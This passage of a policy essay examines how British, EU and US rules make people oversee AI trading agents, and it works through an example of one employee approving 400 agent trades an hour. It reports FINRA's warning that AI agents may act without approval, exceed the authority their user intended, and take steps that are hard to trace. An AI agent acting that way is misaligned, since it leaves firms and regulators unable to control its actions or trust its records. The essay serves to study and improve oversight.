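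But the FCA can more easily enforce expectations against firms it regulates. Mills had advised it to consider asking the government for stronger powers over important technology suppliers, and to review within three to six months whether its remit still covered the right activities. Until a supplier is within that remit, the regulated firm is the FCA's obvious target when a purchased agent fails, even if the firm could not have changed the agent's design.

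### The European Union's requirements for overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under the Act, the overseer should also remain aware of automation bias.

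Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is more precise than asking for a human in the loop, and it answers part of Green's criticism. An employer that puts an untrained clerk in charge of a high-risk system breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximums for small companies.

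The Act's requirements match fairly well the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Authority gives an overseer power over the system, and competence and training help with knowledge. The requirements don't mention time. "Support" might include enough colleagues to share the work, but the Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per person.

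Awareness is a doubtful remedy for automation bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent it. When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This change to the procedure is more likely to work than a reminder, though two people who trust the same machine can still make the same mistake.

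Trading algorithms generally do not fall under these provisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not buying and selling securities. A simple program that divides an order into equal slices may not meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to generate its output. EU trading firms must instead follow the technical standard on algorithmic trading, which Britain inherited.

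The Act's omission of trading is understandable, because the Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, which a mistaken share order rarely threatens directly. But the EU therefore gives a bank employee who reviews AI credit scores a clearer legal claim to training and authority than one who approves an AI agent's trades, although the second employee may have far less time to decide.

Neither will benefit soon, because EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk provisions, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

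### AI agents at American brokers

In the United States, FINRA warned brokers in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, issued in December 2025, that AI agents might act without a human validating or approving their actions, exceed the authority their user intended, and carry out multi-step tasks that are hard to trace afterwards.

In a report, FINRA suggested that brokers consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an AI agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. The report created no new legal duties. Brokers must already supervise their business under FINRA's rules, whatever technology they use, and the Market Access Rule still applies.

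Asking where a human should review an AI's actions is better than a blanket rule, because it lets a firm concentrate its staff's attention on the actions that matter most. But the firm may choose badly. FINRA did not say how many actions one person can review or how a broker should find out whether the review works.

Some financial firms have adopted stronger restrictions themselves. The law firm Freshfields describes a draft report on the industry's use of AI in which firms gave each agent its own identifier, required human approval before agents dealt with outside systems, and put controls on executing transactions. Identifiers would help an investigator establish which agent produced an order, but not whether the person who approved it had a chance to understand it.

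### Four hundred approvals an hour

Suppose an AI agent at a London broker proposes 400 share trades an hour, and one employee must approve each before it goes to an exchange. The employee would have nine seconds per trade on average, and would make 2,800 decisions in a seven-hour day without a break. If 100 proposals arrived in the five minutes after the market opened, the employee would have three seconds for each.

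If one proposal in a thousand were seriously wrong, the employee would see about three of these a day, roughly a thousand harmless trades apart. Nine seconds might be enough to notice an order a thousand times too large, if the screen showed its value clearly, but it would not be enough to check that the agent had read a company's results correctly or that the trade made sense alongside the previous fifty.

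One afternoon, the agent misreads an announcement and proposes to buy $30 million of shares in the wrong company. The order is within the firm's limits. The employee approves it after eight seconds, and the firm loses $4 million. The texts point to different people:

| Text | Who would answer for the trade |
|---|---|
| Treasury Committee report | Nobody directly, since it only recommends guidance, but its concern is the senior manager |
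| Mills Review | The firm and the accountable individuals, if its reasoning extends to trading |
| FCA's October and November publications | Whoever is responsible under the existing rules, which means the firm and possibly a senior manager or the employee |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, because trading is not on the high-risk list |
| FINRA's 2026 report, if the broker were American | The broker under its existing duty to supervise, and possibly the supervisor it had appointed |

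British rules would put the employee in an uncomfortable position. The regulators' Conduct Rules require staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, and the log would show that this person approved the trade. A fair investigator would ask what a competent person could have found in eight seconds. The public might be less forgiving. In experiments, people blamed a human more when the machine had a manual mode, and the approval button could have the same effect.

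A senior manager would have a harder case to answer if the regulator could show that the manager knew about the workload. It takes no technical knowledge to work out that 400 items an hour leaves nine seconds for each. Yet there is no clear statement in these texts that nine seconds is too short, which is the sort of gap that Rundle complained about.

The button might even help the firm avoid the requirements for testing and authorising algorithms. Algorithmic trading by definition involves little or no human intervention, so the firm could argue that those requirements do not apply when a person approves every order. A regulator should reject that argument when each approval takes a few seconds, but the firm would have a log of 2,800 approvals a day to support it. Green identified the same weakness in policies that restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated.

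Adding trading to the AI Act's high-risk list would help somewhat. The firm would then have to ensure that the employee had the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the developer would have to make the agent's output interpretable. But even a well-trained employee with full authority to reject trades would still have only nine seconds, unless a court decided that necessary support included more time.

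A rule requiring meaningful human approval would have to start with the workload. If a proper check takes one minute, one person can approve 60 trades an hour, and 400 would need seven people working without breaks. Few firms would pay for that. They would do better to use hard limits for 390 small trades and send the ten largest or most unusual to an employee, who would have six minutes to check each. Whoever chose the filter would then have considerable control over what went wrong, so the firm should record who that was. At Citigroup, a badly chosen filter hid most of the suspension alerts from the team watching for disorderly markets.

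The rule would also have to cover what happens when the employee doesn't decide in time. If a trade goes ahead unless the employee objects, then in busy periods the employee just watches trades instead of approving them. Letting undecided trades expire would lose the firm some profitable trades but keep the employee in control. The employee's screen would need to show information from outside the agent, such as the original announcement and the firm's total position, because the agent's own explanation may repeat its mistake. And the firm could not set targets that punish the employee for rejecting trades.

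Finally, the rule could require the firm to measure whether approval works, as Green proposed for governments. Each month, the firm could insert 50 deliberately faulty trades into the queue, blocked from reaching an exchange, and count how many the employee rejects. If the employee rejected 20, or 40 per cent, the firm could not honestly describe approval as its main safeguard. The figure would go to the senior manager responsible for the agent, who could slow the agent down, add staff or tighten the limits. If that manager did nothing and a bad trade went through, the regulator could use the figure as evidence of what the manager knew, and the employee could use it as evidence that the job could not be done as designed.
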